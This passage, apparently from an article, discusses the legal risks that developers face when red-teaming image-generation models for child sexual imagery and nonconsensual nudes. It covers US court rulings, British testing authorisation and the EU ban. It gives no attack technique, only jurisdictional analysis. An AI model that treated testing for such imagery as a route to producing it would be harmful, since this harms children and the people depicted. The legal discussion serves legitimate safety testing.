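American developers have no equivalent defence to wait for. They can't rely on the *Ashcroft* ruling, because a tester can't know in advance whether a model will produce an obscene picture or one of an identifiable child. The *Anderegg* ruling wouldn't help much either, because it left the production charge in place.

Tests involving adults are easier. A developer that keeps its test images private doesn't break the federal law on sharing such images, although state laws may be stricter. Using consenting volunteers would further reduce the risk, and Mantzarlis's proposed safe harbour for testing nudifiers also relies on consent.

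A British authorisation would protect testers only from prosecution under British law. An American company that ran the same test on servers in California could still face federal charges. It would probably have to do the work in Britain or pay an authorised British tester to do it, and would still need legal advice before bringing any of the images to the United States. The EU's new ban allows some red teaming, but only where national law recognises a suitable defence, so a company with customers in Britain, the United States and the EU may need a separate legal basis for testing in each.
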